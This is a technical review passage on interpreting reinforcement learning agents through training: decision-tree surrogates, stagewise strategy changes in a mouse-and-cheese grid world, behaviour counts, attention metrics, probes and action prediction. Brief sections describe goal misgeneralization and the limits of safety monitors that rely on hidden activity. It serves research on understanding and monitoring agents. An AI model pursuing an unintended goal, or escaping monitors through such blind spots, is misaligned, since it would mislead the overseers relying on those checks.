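The VIPER algorithm works like DAgger but picks training examples in proportion to how much the choice of action matters in each, before fitting a decision tree. Its trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. With fewer than 1,000 nodes each, they achieved perfect scores on a version of Pong that supplies object positions, on a simpler Pong-like game and on balancing a pole.

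The same weights can turn agreement into a more useful score:

weighted agreement = (total stakes of the states where the actions match) / (total stakes of all states)

In the example of the robot crossing a building, suppose the stakes are 1 at the fork and 0.01 at each of the other 19 steps. Agreement weighted by these stakes is 99% for the surrogate that errs at the pillar and 16% for the one that errs at the fork. Plain agreement was 95% for both.

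The weights depend on the worst available action rather than the one the surrogate chose, so a harmless disagreement can count as a serious error. For example, if a robot can safely pass a pit on the left or the right but could also walk into it, a surrogate that goes right when the agent goes left is penalised heavily. The weights also need accurate Q values. For agents that have none, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the action probabilities, which measures how strongly the agent prefers an action and may not match the action's value.

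No weighting can help if the surrogate is too simple to approximate the agent's policy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that trees extracted in this way perform poorly when a tree is a poor approximation of the original policy. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but still do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

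Researchers should report agreement and return together, because each reveals failures that the other does not. Al-Tamari and Kadour's decision tree kept the pole up for 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, as the original agent did. But the success rate does not show that the agent held the pole almost still with smooth forces, while the tree rocked it back and forth with rapid switches of direction. The study is a student project, and its figures need checking, because the swings it reports are wider than the angle at which an episode is supposed to end.

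A perfect return over a set of test episodes does not rule out rare failures either. Bastani and colleagues' tree for the simpler Pong-like game scored perfectly, but a mathematical check of every possible starting position found one from which it would lose. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem.

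## Sudden changes of strategy: a theory and its test in a grid world

Researchers can fit a surrogate model to an agent without knowing its strategy beforehand, but if they already know which strategies to expect, they can instead measure how close each checkpoint comes to each one. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) did this in a small maze-like task. They also used the task to test a mathematical theory of why an agent may keep to one strategy for a long time and then switch abruptly.

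### A mouse that looks for cheese

The agent is a mouse in a room of 11 × 11 cells. It can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into a wall. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so a mouse that needs T steps gets a return of γ^(T−1). The mouse starts in a random cell. The cheese is in the top left corner in a fixed share of episodes (corner episodes) and in a random cell in the rest (scattered episodes).

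The mouse's network has roughly 200,000 weights and outputs a probability for each move. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Each run lasted 8,138 updates, or about five billion steps. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly:

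regret = best achievable return − agent's return

Many runs went through three stages. In the drift stage, the mouse goes up or left with equal probability, whatever it sees. In the corner stage, it takes a shortest route to the top left corner and passes through the cheese if the cheese lies on the way. In the cheese stage, it takes a shortest route to the cheese, wherever that is.

Drifting works better than it sounds, because the top and left walls guide the mouse into the corner. From a cell five columns and five rows away, the shortest route takes ten steps and drifting takes about 12.5 on average, since some moves only push against a wall. Counting positions on the grid gives these success rates for perfect versions of the three strategies:

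| Strategy | Success in corner episodes | Success in scattered episodes | Overall, with 40% corner episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | almost 100% | 8% | 45% |
| Corner | 100% | 29% | 57% |
| Cheese | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### How to tell which stage a checkpoint is in

A policy in this room is a list of four probabilities for each of the 14,520 combinations. Elliott and colleagues measure how far that list is from the nearest policy that follows a given strategy:

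relative distance = √(sum of squared differences) / √(number of probabilities the strategy fixes)

They assign a checkpoint to a stage if its distance from that stage's strategy is below 0.15. The drift strategy fixes all four probabilities in every square, at 0.5 each for up and left and zero for down and right. A mouse that goes up with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4 in every square is at a distance of 0.07, so it counts as drifting. If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, the distance is 0.18 and the mouse does not count as drifting.

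The cheese strategy constrains the mouse much less. It only requires each move to bring the mouse closer to the cheese. In 83% of the combinations, the cheese is in a different row and a different column, so two moves are equally good. If one mouse always moved vertically first and another horizontally first, their action agreement would be only 17%, but both would be at distance zero from the cheese strategy. Because switching between equally short routes doesn't change this distance, it can't be mistaken for a change of stage, though it could be in a direct comparison of checkpoints.

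A weakness of the measure is that it gives every combination the same weight. The cheese is in the corner in only 120 of the 14,520 combinations, so what the mouse does in those cases hardly affects the distance, even though they make up a large share of training episodes.

The measured timing of the stages also depends on the cutoff. The researchers' detection rules for the corner strategy allow any mix of up and left, except along the top and left walls and when the mouse is in line with the cheese. A drifting mouse breaks these rules in only about a quarter of the combinations, so the two strategies are close together. With a cutoff above 0.16, the program reports the corner stage too early. Lowering the cutoff to 0.085 lengthens the measured time between the drift and corner stages by as much as 43%. The time between the corner and cheese stages is less sensitive, staying within 25% of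 its original value for cutoffs from 0.08 to 0.16. With a cutoff below 0.05, the program detects no stages in any run.

### What delays or removes a stage

The researchers trained mice in 12 settings, with 14 or 15 random seeds for each. They used four shares of corner episodes and three discount factors. The drift stage always began early. How long the mouse took to reach the corner stage depended on the setting, and a simple formula fits the results closely:

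updates = −180 + 688 × (share of scattered episodes) + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

Its largest error is about 9%. It gives these numbers of updates:

| Corner episodes | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 598 | 850 | 1,605 |
| 50% | 667 | 919 | 1,674 |
| 40% | 736 | 988 | no corner stage |
| 30% | 805 | 1,056 (some runs skip the stage) | no corner stage |

In the two settings marked "no corner stage", every mouse went straight from drifting to seeking the cheese.

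The effect of the discount factor makes sense because a higher γ reduces the penalty for delay, so the mouse gains less by taking the shortest route instead of drifting. When the cheese is in the corner, ten steps away as in the earlier example, the shortest route earns 0.053 more than drifting if γ is 0.97, 0.039 more if it is 0.98 and 0.022 more if it is 0.99.

The last stage can also come very late. In the first version of the study, which used slightly different settings, some mice trained with 53% corner episodes and a discount factor of 0.99 had still not reached the cheese stage after five billion steps. If every episode is a corner episode, the mouse has no reason to learn the cheese strategy. The earlier stages do not appear when there are no corner episodes, because the mouse then has no reason to favour the corner.

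### Measuring complexity with the LLC

The theory requires a measure of how complex each solution is. Elliott and colleagues use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how precisely a network's weights have to be set. Take all the weight settings near a solution and keep those whose regret is within a small amount ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks, the volume of settings that remain shrinks roughly in proportion to

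ε^λ

where λ is the LLC. With an LLC of 1, halving ε halves the volume. With an LLC of 28, it divides the volume by about 268 million. In the simplest case, the regret rises like a bowl when the weights move in some directions and stays flat in all the others. The LLC is then half the number of directions that matter.

The exact value is out of reach for a network of this size, so the researchers estimate it. Starting from a checkpoint, they take thousands of small random steps through the space of weights, with one pull towards lower regret and another back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

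LLC ≈ 1,000 × (average regret during the walk − regret at the checkpoint)

where the factor of 1,000 is a setting they chose. They used five walks of 6,000 steps per checkpoint, which took about five hours of computing on a graphics card. Training a mouse from start to finish took about three hours on a slightly older card.

The main results come from 25 runs with 40% corner episodes and a discount factor of 0.98, with estimates at six points in each stage. The mouse went through all three stages in 23 of the runs.

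| Stage | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 28 | 6 |
| Corner | 126 | 47 |
| Cheese | 329 | 85 |

Each time the regret dropped sharply, the LLC rose sharply. The mean LLCs were in the same order in the study's first version, at about 31, 107 and 562, though the setting was slightly different. The order is therefore better established than the size of the steps. The researchers chose the setting for the main analysis because it produced the most runs with both transitions, so these runs are not typical of all 12 settings.

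In the second half of the cheese stage, the LLC slowly fell while the mouse kept the same strategy. Elliott and colleagues think the network was settling on a simpler way to produce the same behaviour. If so, the LLC can reveal changes that comparing actions would miss, but a change in the LLC does not by itself show that the agent acts differently.

The estimate might rise simply because a better mouse has more return to lose. Random changes to the weights can't reduce a mouse's return by more than it already earns, so a poor mouse can't have a very high estimate. Relatedly, the researchers note that regret has an upper limit, unlike the usual loss in supervised learning, where a network learns from correct answers. A walk that strays too far therefore mostly measures mice with no particular skill.

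They checked whether the LLC is a linear function of the return and found that it is not (p ≈ 0.0001), though this does not rule out a nonlinear relationship. They also checked the overall size of the weights, which grew smoothly, without the steps seen in the LLC.

A third result addresses the objection more directly. The researchers also estimated the LLC using only corner episodes, where the corner and cheese strategies both have zero regret and so can lose the same amount of return. In the first version of the study, the mean estimate was still much higher in the cheese stage (246) than in the corner stage (103), although the standard deviation in the cheese stage was 149. A likely reason for the difference is that a cheese-seeking network uses the cheese's position to work out its direction, and random changes can disrupt this process even when the cheese is in the corner. The revised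 paper moves the comparison to an appendix and says that the transition is frequently visible but that these estimates vary much more than the main ones.

### Why a simpler strategy can come first

The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner keeps a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrives. After n episodes, the probability of a setting w is proportional to

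prior(w) × exp(−n × estimated regret of w)

The prior is the probability before any data is seen. The episodes may come from many different policies, so the researchers estimate the regret of w by giving an episode more weight if w was more likely to choose its actions than the policy that produced it was.

The next step is to compare whole regions of similar settings instead of single ones. The probability of a region around a solution with regret G depends on two factors. The first, exp(−nG), penalises regret. The second is how much of the region does almost as well as the solution itself. After n episodes, "almost as well" means a regret within about 1/n, and the volume of such settings shrinks roughly as n^(−λ). Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

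free energy ≈ nG + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. Since n grows faster than log n, complexity matters more at first and regret matters more later. A simple solution with high regret can therefore be the most probable for a while, until a more complex solution with lower regret overtakes it. The two are equally probable at the critical amount of data n*, where

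n* / log n* = complexity gap / regret gap

Suppose the better solution's LLC is 100 higher and its regret is 0.05 lower. The right-hand side is then 2,000. With natural logarithms, n* is about 19,800. (The equation has another solution just above n = 1, which is too small for the formula to mean anything.)

| Episodes | Regret term (0.05 n) | Complexity term (100 log n) | More probable region |
|---|---|---|---|
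| 5,000 | 250 | 852 | simple, by an enormous factor |
| 19,600 | 980 | 988 | simple, by about 4,000 to 1 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 990 | complex, by about 16,000 to 1 |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 1,082 | complex, by an enormous factor |

Between 19,600 and 20,000 episodes, a 2% increase in data, the odds go from thousands to one in favour of the simple solution to thousands to one against it. Both terms of the free energy change smoothly, but the switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy.

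The main theorem requires that no episode can bring more than the best expected return from its starting position. Deterministic environments like the mouse's room meet this condition as long as the network can represent an optimal policy. A game of chance may violate it because a lucky episode can beat the best expected return. For example, if a safe choice gives 0.6 and a gamble gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the best expected return is 0.6, but a successful gamble returns 1. The theorem needs a further condition to cover solutions that are only locally optimal, like the earlier strategies.

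The theorem also assumes that the network's output varies smoothly, in the mathematical sense, with its weights. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover the mouse's network, whose ReLU units replace negative numbers with zero and so have a kink.

### How well the theory fits the mouse

The theory describes Bayesian learning, but the mouse learned by gradient descent, which improves a single setting of the weights step by step. Elliott and colleagues say that the relationship between the two is still an open question. Their experiment supports the predicted direction of change, from simple strategies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, but the timing of the changes is a harder test of the theory.

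A rough calculation is possible for the main setting, using perfect versions of the strategies and the measured LLCs:

| Change of strategy | Fall in regret | Rise in LLC | Rise in LLC / fall in regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift to corner | 0.14 | 98 | 700 |
| Corner to cheese | 0.37 | 203 | 550 |

The corner strategy is more probable than drifting only when n / log n is above 700, and more probable than the cheese strategy only when it is below 550. No amount of data meets both conditions, so the corner strategy is never the most probable. On these numbers, a Bayesian learner would switch straight from drifting to seeking the cheese after about 5,000 episodes. The real mice almost always went through the corner stage first. They took about 990 updates to reach it, each using at least 9,600 episodes, for a total of more than nine million.

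The mismatch in episode counts is not surprising, because gradient descent uses data quite differently. The corner stage is a bigger problem for the theory. Either the LLC estimates are too rough for this calculation, or the corner stage results from the route gradient descent takes through weight space.

The theory has a similar problem with the share of scattered episodes. The corner strategy earns about 0.19 more than drifting in a scattered episode and only about 0.07 more in a corner episode, so a larger share of scattered episodes widens the regret gap. If the complexity gap stays the same, the formula predicts an earlier switch, but the mice switched later. The theory explains why simple strategies might come first, but it can't yet predict when an agent trained by gradient descent will abandon them.

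### Stopping before the last stage

In the training run that serves as the researchers' main example, the mouse was still in the corner stage after about 2,000 updates. Stopping training then would have produced an agent that moves competently but heads for the wrong place. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The cheese is always in the corner in corner episodes, so only scattered episodes can show whether the mouse is after the cheese or the corner.

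With 40% corner episodes, the problem is easy to notice because the corner strategy succeeds only 57% of the time. If scattered episodes made up 1% of training, the strategy would succeed 99.3% of the time. The average return would be almost perfect, and a test with the cheese in the corner would not reveal the problem.

The free energy formula suggests that such a stage could also last much longer. If the complexity gap between the corner and cheese strategies stayed at 203, the critical amount of data would be about 4,600 episodes when 60% of episodes are scattered and about 420,000 when 1% are. The comparison with the real mice shows that these numbers can't be taken literally, but they illustrate why rare exceptions may be slow to change an agent's strategy, since getting them wrong lowers the average reward so little.

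Elliott and colleagues contrast this with a common view of training, in which later policies refine and add to earlier ones and an imperfect agent simply needs more optimisation. On their view, an earlier policy may be a different kind of solution, and it can remain the most probable one as long as

complexity gap > (n / log n) × regret gap

This matters for safety arguments that assume training has come close enough to an optimal policy. An agent with a small remaining regret could have nearly learned the intended strategy or fully learned a different one. The mouse experiment shows that the second case can happen, at least in a small room. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that similar reasoning applies to reward models that learn to favour long answers and to agents that seek resources because this helps in many environments.

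### Sudden and gradual change beyond the grid

The method is hard to apply to larger agents. Elliott and colleagues could list the mouse's strategies, compare them with its policy in every possible state, and calculate the regret exactly. None of this is practical in an Atari game. Even in the small room, a few mice went through an unexpected intermediate stage, in which their routes were optimal only when they were on one side of the cheese. A program given only the expected strategies would leave checkpoints from this stage unclassified or assign them to the wrong stage.

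The LLC doesn't require a list of strategies, which makes it more promising for larger agents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes it as a signature of a model's effective complexity. Researchers have also estimated the LLC for separate parts of a language model to follow how those parts take on different roles during training. Doing the same for a reinforcement learning agent could show which layers change at a transition.

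Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) take another approach in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*. They measure susceptibilities, which describe how quantities calculated around a checkpoint respond to a slight change in the task, such as a different mix of starting positions. They report that in a simple grid world, susceptibilities reveal internal development that the learned policy does not show. This supports the idea that a network can change while its behaviour stays the same, but it comes from a similar kind of task and largely the same group, including four of the five researchers behind the mouse study.

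Whether larger agents also change abruptly may depend on how broadly one measures. Researchers have described stages in the development of the chess program AlphaZero. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports relatively distinct transitions in how successive checkpoints of a language model respond to reinforcement learning, at times that differ between tasks. An agent that learns many skills could change abruptly in each one at a different time while its average return rose smoothly. To look for stages in such an agent, one would have to track each skill separately.

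## Behaviour counts, attention and internal signals followed through training

Researchers track both what the agent does during training, such as how far it moves objects, and what happens in its network, such as which parts of the observation influence its output. Plotting several of these measures against training time shows which changes first. An internal signal that reliably changed before the agent's behaviour did would give early warning of a new strategy.

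### Counting what agents do

The best-known behaviour counts come from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI described a game of hide-and-seek. Two teams of simulated agents played in an arena with boxes and ramps that they could move and lock in place. The hiders earned reward when they were all out of sight, and the seekers earned reward when they could see a hider. Each game began with a preparation phase in which the seekers could not move.

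The agents went through six strategies. At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. The hiders then built shelters out of boxes, and the seekers used ramps to climb in. The hiders learned to lock the ramps far away. After about 380 million games, the seekers began climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. In response, the hiders locked all the boxes before building.

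The reward curve doesn't reliably show this sequence, because one team's gain is the other's loss and the curve stays flat if both improve at the same rate. Baker and colleagues therefore recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, both during preparation and over the whole game. Only the hiders can move during preparation, so a rise in box movement then suggests they have started building shelters. A rise in the number of locked ramps suggests they are defending against climbers.

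The researchers plotted these counts for three training runs. Most of the strategies also counter the one before, so their order is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But a count can distinguish strategies only if they differ in what is counted. If a box travels a long way, a seeker may be pushing it or riding on it, and someone has to watch the game to tell which.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, tracked a wider set of behaviour counts in ForageWorld, a single-agent survival game. The arena has 96 × 96 cells, and the agent sees only a 9 × 11 window. The agent has to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and its reward depends on how many of four levels (health, food, water and energy) are above half. It learns with PPO, and its recurrent network lets it remember places it has left.

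Early in training, the agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. Around iteration 20,000, several counts changed abruptly. The agents travelled further, made tools much more often and balanced food against water differently.

"Abruptly" is relative to how often the researchers measured. One iteration covers 64 steps in each of 1,024 parallel copies of the game, or 65,536 steps. They logged data every 2,048 iterations, which is about 134 million steps, so a full run of three billion steps has only about 22 measurements. A change that took 100 million steps would look instantaneous, and nobody could tell which count moved first.

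The timing of the change is also suspicious because the study's baseline settings schedule pruning, which removes most of the network's weights, at 20,000 too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that unpruned agents performed about equally well, so pruning probably does not explain the agents' overall success, but it could still explain when the shift occurred. The two may also coincide simply because the researchers deliberately scheduled pruning for after the baseline agent had begun to perform reasonably well. Plotting the same counts for the unpruned agents would show whether pruning caused the shift.

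### The greedy-choice comparison

The ForageWorld study also tracked policy entropy and the cross-entropy between the agent's actions and "greedy choice baselines". Cross-entropy measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another set of choices. If the baseline names one action in each state, the natural formula is

cross-entropy = average over states of −log π(baseline's action | s)

Cross-entropy is low when the agent gives the baseline's action a high probability. During training, entropy fell and cross-entropy rose, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret as growing confidence in goal-directed actions.

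The fall in entropy shows that the agent became more decisive. The meaning of the rise in cross-entropy depends on the "greedy" baseline, which the paper does not define. "Greedy" usually refers to the policy's own most likely action, but it could also refer to a short-sighted rule such as "walk to the nearest cow". The invented policies below choose among four actions.

| Policy | Entropy | Cross-entropy with the rule | Cross-entropy with the policy's own top action |
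|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained: 0.25 for every action | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Follows the rule: 0.91 for its action, 0.03 for each other | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Departs from the rule: 0.03 for its action, 0.91 for one other, 0.03 for each of the rest | 0.40 | 3.51 | 0.09 |

If the baseline is the policy's own top action, the cross-entropy can never exceed the entropy. Because the entropy falls during training, the cross-entropy could rise only while it stayed below the entropy, so this choice of baseline is unlikely to explain the published trend.

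A short-sighted rule fits better. The agent would then be growing more confident in actions the rule would not choose. These might be far-sighted, like leaving a nearby cow for a richer area, or they might be a bad habit, like standing still, which would produce the same two curves. The agents' long survival and wide travel are the evidence that their choices had improved.

A rise in cross-entropy also does not necessarily mean that the agent follows the rule less often. Suppose it gives the rule's action a probability of 0.99 in 80% of states and 0.0001 in the rest. Its most likely action now matches the rule in 80% of states, yet the cross-entropy is 1.85, higher than for the untrained policy. A few confident departures outweigh many matches because the logarithm penalises very small probabilities heavily. Also reporting how often the agent's most likely action matches the rule would avoid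 this ambiguity.

The second curve may also add no information. The study lists the policy's entropy and the log-probability of the selected action among its logged variables, but no action from a greedy rule. For actions drawn from the policy, the average log-probability is the negative of the entropy. If the researchers plotted that average, the second curve is the first one upside down.

### Adding up attention by object

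Researchers can also follow attribution scores, often called "attention", through training. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) develops a measure of attention to each object on the screen. The 2025 study by Beylier and colleagues uses a revised version of this measure, and linked attention to bricks in Breakout with sensitivity to their colour.

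Both versions rely on layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons in the layer below according to how much each contributed. It then repeats the division, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The researchers do this in two passes. The first finds the neurons in the last hidden layer that account for 90% of the output, and the second traces each of those neurons back to the image. In the 2025 version,

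attention to an object = average over observations of Σₖ Rₖ × (sum of Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾ over the object's pixels)

where Rₖ is the contribution of neuron k to the output and Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the contribution of pixel p to neuron k.

The 2024 version averages over the object's pixels instead of summing, which can reverse the ranking. If a ball covers four pixels with a score of 0.05 each and a wall of bricks covers 600 pixels with a score of 0.001 each, the sums are 0.2 and 0.6, so the bricks rank first. By the average, the ball scores 50 times as high. Neither measure is wrong, but only the sum supports the claim that the agent attends mostly to the bricks.

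The two studies use the same three variants of Pong: the ordinary game, one with a second ball that brings no reward, and one in which the agent also earns a point for hitting the second ball and loses one for missing it. In 2025, Beylier and colleagues followed ten agents on each variant. The agents' attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to their own paddle. This last change coincided with a rise in the agent's score. The 2024 study had found the same late rise, although its training curves appear to show only one agent per variant.

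The order makes sense because knowing where its own paddle is helps the agent only if it can follow the ball. A number may come first simply because it is large and bright. An untrained network has not yet learned which objects matter, so its attention presumably depends on the size and brightness of the shapes on the screen.

In Breakout, agents trained with all four algorithms in the 2025 study shifted attention from the bricks and score display towards the ball and paddle before their scores noticeably improved. The general pattern held with three other attribution methods, each tested on five agents per algorithm. This is some of the best evidence that an internal measure can change before performance does.

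The order can also reflect how the researchers designed the reward. In another of their tasks, a simulated human arm with 26 muscles learned to park a remote-controlled car with a joystick. Attention to the arm's own position and movement increased first, and attention to vision later. This matches the order of the rewards, which were mainly for reaching the joystick at first and for parking the car later. It is unclear how many agents these curves are based on, because the paper gives the number as three in one place and ten in another.

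### When attention to the score display matters

An agent has no obvious reason to attend to the score display, since the score has no effect on how the balls move. The 2024 study tested whether the display influenced behaviour. Beylier and colleagues took 50 agents trained with two rewarding balls and made them choose between the balls on 100 fixed trajectories. They repeated the test with every combination of displayed scores from 0 to 20 for the opponent and 0 to 40 for the agent, 861 in all.

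The displayed scores did affect which ball the agents chose. Some agents mostly went for the first ball until their own displayed score approached 40, then tended to choose the second. This could be sensible, because the game ends when the agent reaches 41 points, and the second ball earns reward without ending the game. Other agents changed their preference depending on whether the opponent had more or fewer than ten points, for no obvious reason.

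The researchers changed only the displayed numbers and kept the trajectories the same, so the numbers must have caused the change in choice. They used the attention measure to decide what to test, and the experiment showed a dependence that few people would have guessed from watching the agents play.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Object labels cannot capture an idea such as "the king is in danger". To look for ideas of this kind, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes on DeepMind's chess program, which learned by playing against itself. A probe is a small model trained to predict a known quantity from the activity of a network's neurons. In its linear form it is

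predicted concept value = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations in one layer and the other terms are fitted to many chess positions. The concepts included material (the value of the pieces on the board), king safety and mobility, with values calculated by a conventional chess program. The researchers fitted probes to different layers of the network at many checkpoints, which showed when each concept became readable and where in the network.

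Many human concepts became easier to read from the network during training. McGrath and colleagues also studied which opening moves the network preferred at each checkpoint. They report that AlphaZero first learned the value of the pieces, then picked up basic opening knowledge in a short burst, and then refined its openings over hundreds of thousands of training steps. Its choices were spread over many first moves early on and later narrowed, whereas human opening play historically began with a few favourites and became more varied.

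Opening preferences are behaviour, so this study tracks internal and behavioural changes on the same time axis. That is more useful than comparing probes with playing strength alone. It also doesn't require the program to play like a human, and AlphaGo Zero's move predictions had shown that similarity to human play is a limited guide to skill.

A successful probe does not establish that the network uses the concept. Some quantities are already in the input, such as the number of white pawns, which is the sum of the squares marked as containing one. A linear probe can find it from the raw board without any learning by the network. Concepts are also related to each other, so a probe for king safety might partly be measuring how many pieces have left the board. Probes are most informative when they do much better on a trained layer than on the raw board or an untrained network.

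### A jump in the network's gradients

Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Collective variables of neural networks*, report a signal that needs no labels for objects or concepts. For each observation, they calculate the gradient of the network's output, which describes how the output would respond to a small change in each weight. They then compare every pair of observations:

Θᵢⱼ = (gradient for observation i) · (gradient for observation j)

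The resulting table is the empirical neural tangent kernel. A large value of Θᵢⱼ means that learning from observation j also changes the output for observation i. The same overlap lets an update cause churn in states outside its batch.

They summarise the kernel with two numbers. The trace, Σᵢ Θᵢᵢ, is the sum of the squared gradient lengths and shows how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the weights. The entropy is

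S = −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the kernel's eigenvalues, rescaled to add up to 1. This is unrelated to policy entropy. It shows how many independent directions the gradients cover, as an example with two observations illustrates:

| Gradients for the two observations | Rescaled eigenvalues | Kernel entropy | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical, length 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 60° apart, length 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 |
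| at right angles, length 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| at right angles, length 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 8 |

When the entropy rises, the network can adjust its response to one observation with less effect on the others. Tovey and colleagues call this "structure formation".

One study followed an actor-critic agent learning Pong. After about 1,000 episodes, the entropy and trace rose sharply, particularly in the actor. The researchers report that this happened in the episode just before the agent began to earn positive rewards, and conclude that the network had found structure in the game that it could then use.

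A lead of one episode is very short, and the way the data were collected could have produced it. An agent earns each episode's reward with the weights it has before the next update. If the researchers recorded the reward first and calculated the kernel after the update, the kernel would describe a slightly newer network than the reward did. Changes that happened at the same time would then look as if the kernel had changed one episode earlier.

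The measurements may also have been too far apart. Tovey and colleagues report calculating these quantities only every 10 to 1,000 epochs for their larger models, including the Pong agent. If an epoch here means an episode, "the episode before" must refer to the previous measurement.

The kernel also needs a set of observations, which the researchers collected from an untrained agent, an occasionally successful one and one at the end of training. Nobody can calculate this version of the signal during a first training run, because the later observations do not exist yet.

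### Predicting the next moves from the inner state

Internal signals can also come before behaviour within a single episode. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how well they could predict an agent's next five actions in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

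The researchers compared four types of agent. Two of them plan explicitly with a world model, which is a learned simulation of the game. For each agent, they trained one predictor that received only the current state and action, and another that also received the agent's inner state. The table shows the results for predictors trained on 50,000 recorded steps.

| Agent | How it chooses actions | Inner state given to the predictor | Effect on action prediction |
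|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | searches a world model by a fixed procedure | the simulated sequence it visited most | rises from 40% to 87% |
| Thinker | learns how to use a world model | all its simulated sequences | similar gain |
| DRC | has no world model but shows some signs of planning | activity in its recurrent layers | moderate gain |
| IMPALA | does not plan | activity in its last convolutional layer | moderate gain |

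If errors were independent, 40% accuracy over five actions would correspond to about 83% per action, and 87% to about 97%. MuZero was therefore fairly predictable even without its plan. A predictor judged on single actions would have shown a much smaller improvement.

The plan helps because it is already a list of intended moves, although MuZero searches again at every step and may choose different ones. The gains for DRC and IMPALA are harder to interpret. Chung and colleagues do not determine whether these agents' hidden activity contains plans or just describes the puzzle in a form that makes the predictor easier to train.

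They also trained a separate world model for DRC and IMPALA, let the agent play five steps in it, and gave the predictor the resulting simulation. This made the two agents more predictable than the explicit planners were from their plans. The agents and the world model were deterministic and the model was nearly exact, so the simulated steps almost matched the ones the agent went on to take.

The advantage depended on the quality of the model. The researchers made the model much smaller, made the game ignore a quarter of the agent's actions, or displayed the character slightly away from its true position. These changes generally harmed action prediction less when it relied on the planners' inner states than on simulation. A plan made with a flawed model can still reveal what the agent intends, but simulating the agent in that model can put it in situations it has never met.

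Predicting events gave different results. The researchers painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the reward, and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The inner states of DRC and IMPALA did not help with this prediction. Networks may not represent things that are irrelevant to their reward, so a safety monitor that relied on hidden activity could miss an event that matters to people but does not affect the agent's reward.

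All these agents had finished training, so the study does not show how predictability develops, but repeating it at successive checkpoints could. For MuZero, a widening gap between how well the agent can be predicted with and without its plan could show when the plan starts to add information beyond the current state.

### Does internal change come first?

To show that internal change comes before behavioural change, a study needs several runs, frequent measurements and a signal chosen in advance. The studies that follow agents through training fall short of these requirements in different ways.

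| Study | Runs behind the training curves | Time between measurements | Choices that depended on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | five for the performance curves | 2,048 iterations | pruning step and other settings based on how agents performed or behaved |
| Beylier and colleagues, 2024 | apparently one per variant | not stated | periods of rising score marked by hand |
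| Beylier and colleagues, 2025 | ten per algorithm or Pong variant | different for each game | measurement intervals based on observed learning |
| Tovey and colleagues | one Pong agent described | possibly 10 epochs or more | observations from the end of training |

Visual comparisons can be even coarser in time. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandey, 2025) compared attribution maps by eye at five points in a million steps of training. Two of these points are 400,000 steps apart, and the maps could not show when in that interval a change happened.

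Repeated runs matter because two curves that change at about the same time will rarely do so at exactly the same measurement. If neither truly leads, a given signal has about an even chance of changing first in any one run, and a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of changing first in all of five runs. Testing more signals makes such a result more likely to occur by chance. With ten independent signals, the chance that at least one leads in all five runs is about 27%. To guard against this, researchers can choose the signal, the threshold and the amount of smoothing on some runs and then test them on new ones.

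A more basic problem is that the attention and gradient studies compare internal signals with the score rather than with behaviour. A Pong agent could learn to move towards the ball but still arrive too late. It would keep losing every point, so its score would stay flat even though its behaviour had changed a great deal. If its attention to the ball rose at the same time, the internal change would come before any change in score but not before the change in behaviour.

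Action agreement on fixed test states could separate these cases. An internal signal changes before behaviour only if it changes while the agent's action probabilities on those states stay within their normal range. Neither the attention studies nor the gradient study reports this comparison. There is fair evidence that attention can change before the score does, especially in Breakout, but little evidence that it changes before the agent acts differently. In the maze experiment with the mouse, even the LLC rose as the regret fell, not clearly before.

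### Correlation and intervention

Even a signal that appeared before the new behaviour in every run might not cause it, because almost everything changes together during training. A network may become more sensitive to the ball, develop more varied gradients and win more points because all three result from the same updates. Such a signal could still be a useful warning, as a falling barometer is before a storm, but changing it would not necessarily change the behaviour.

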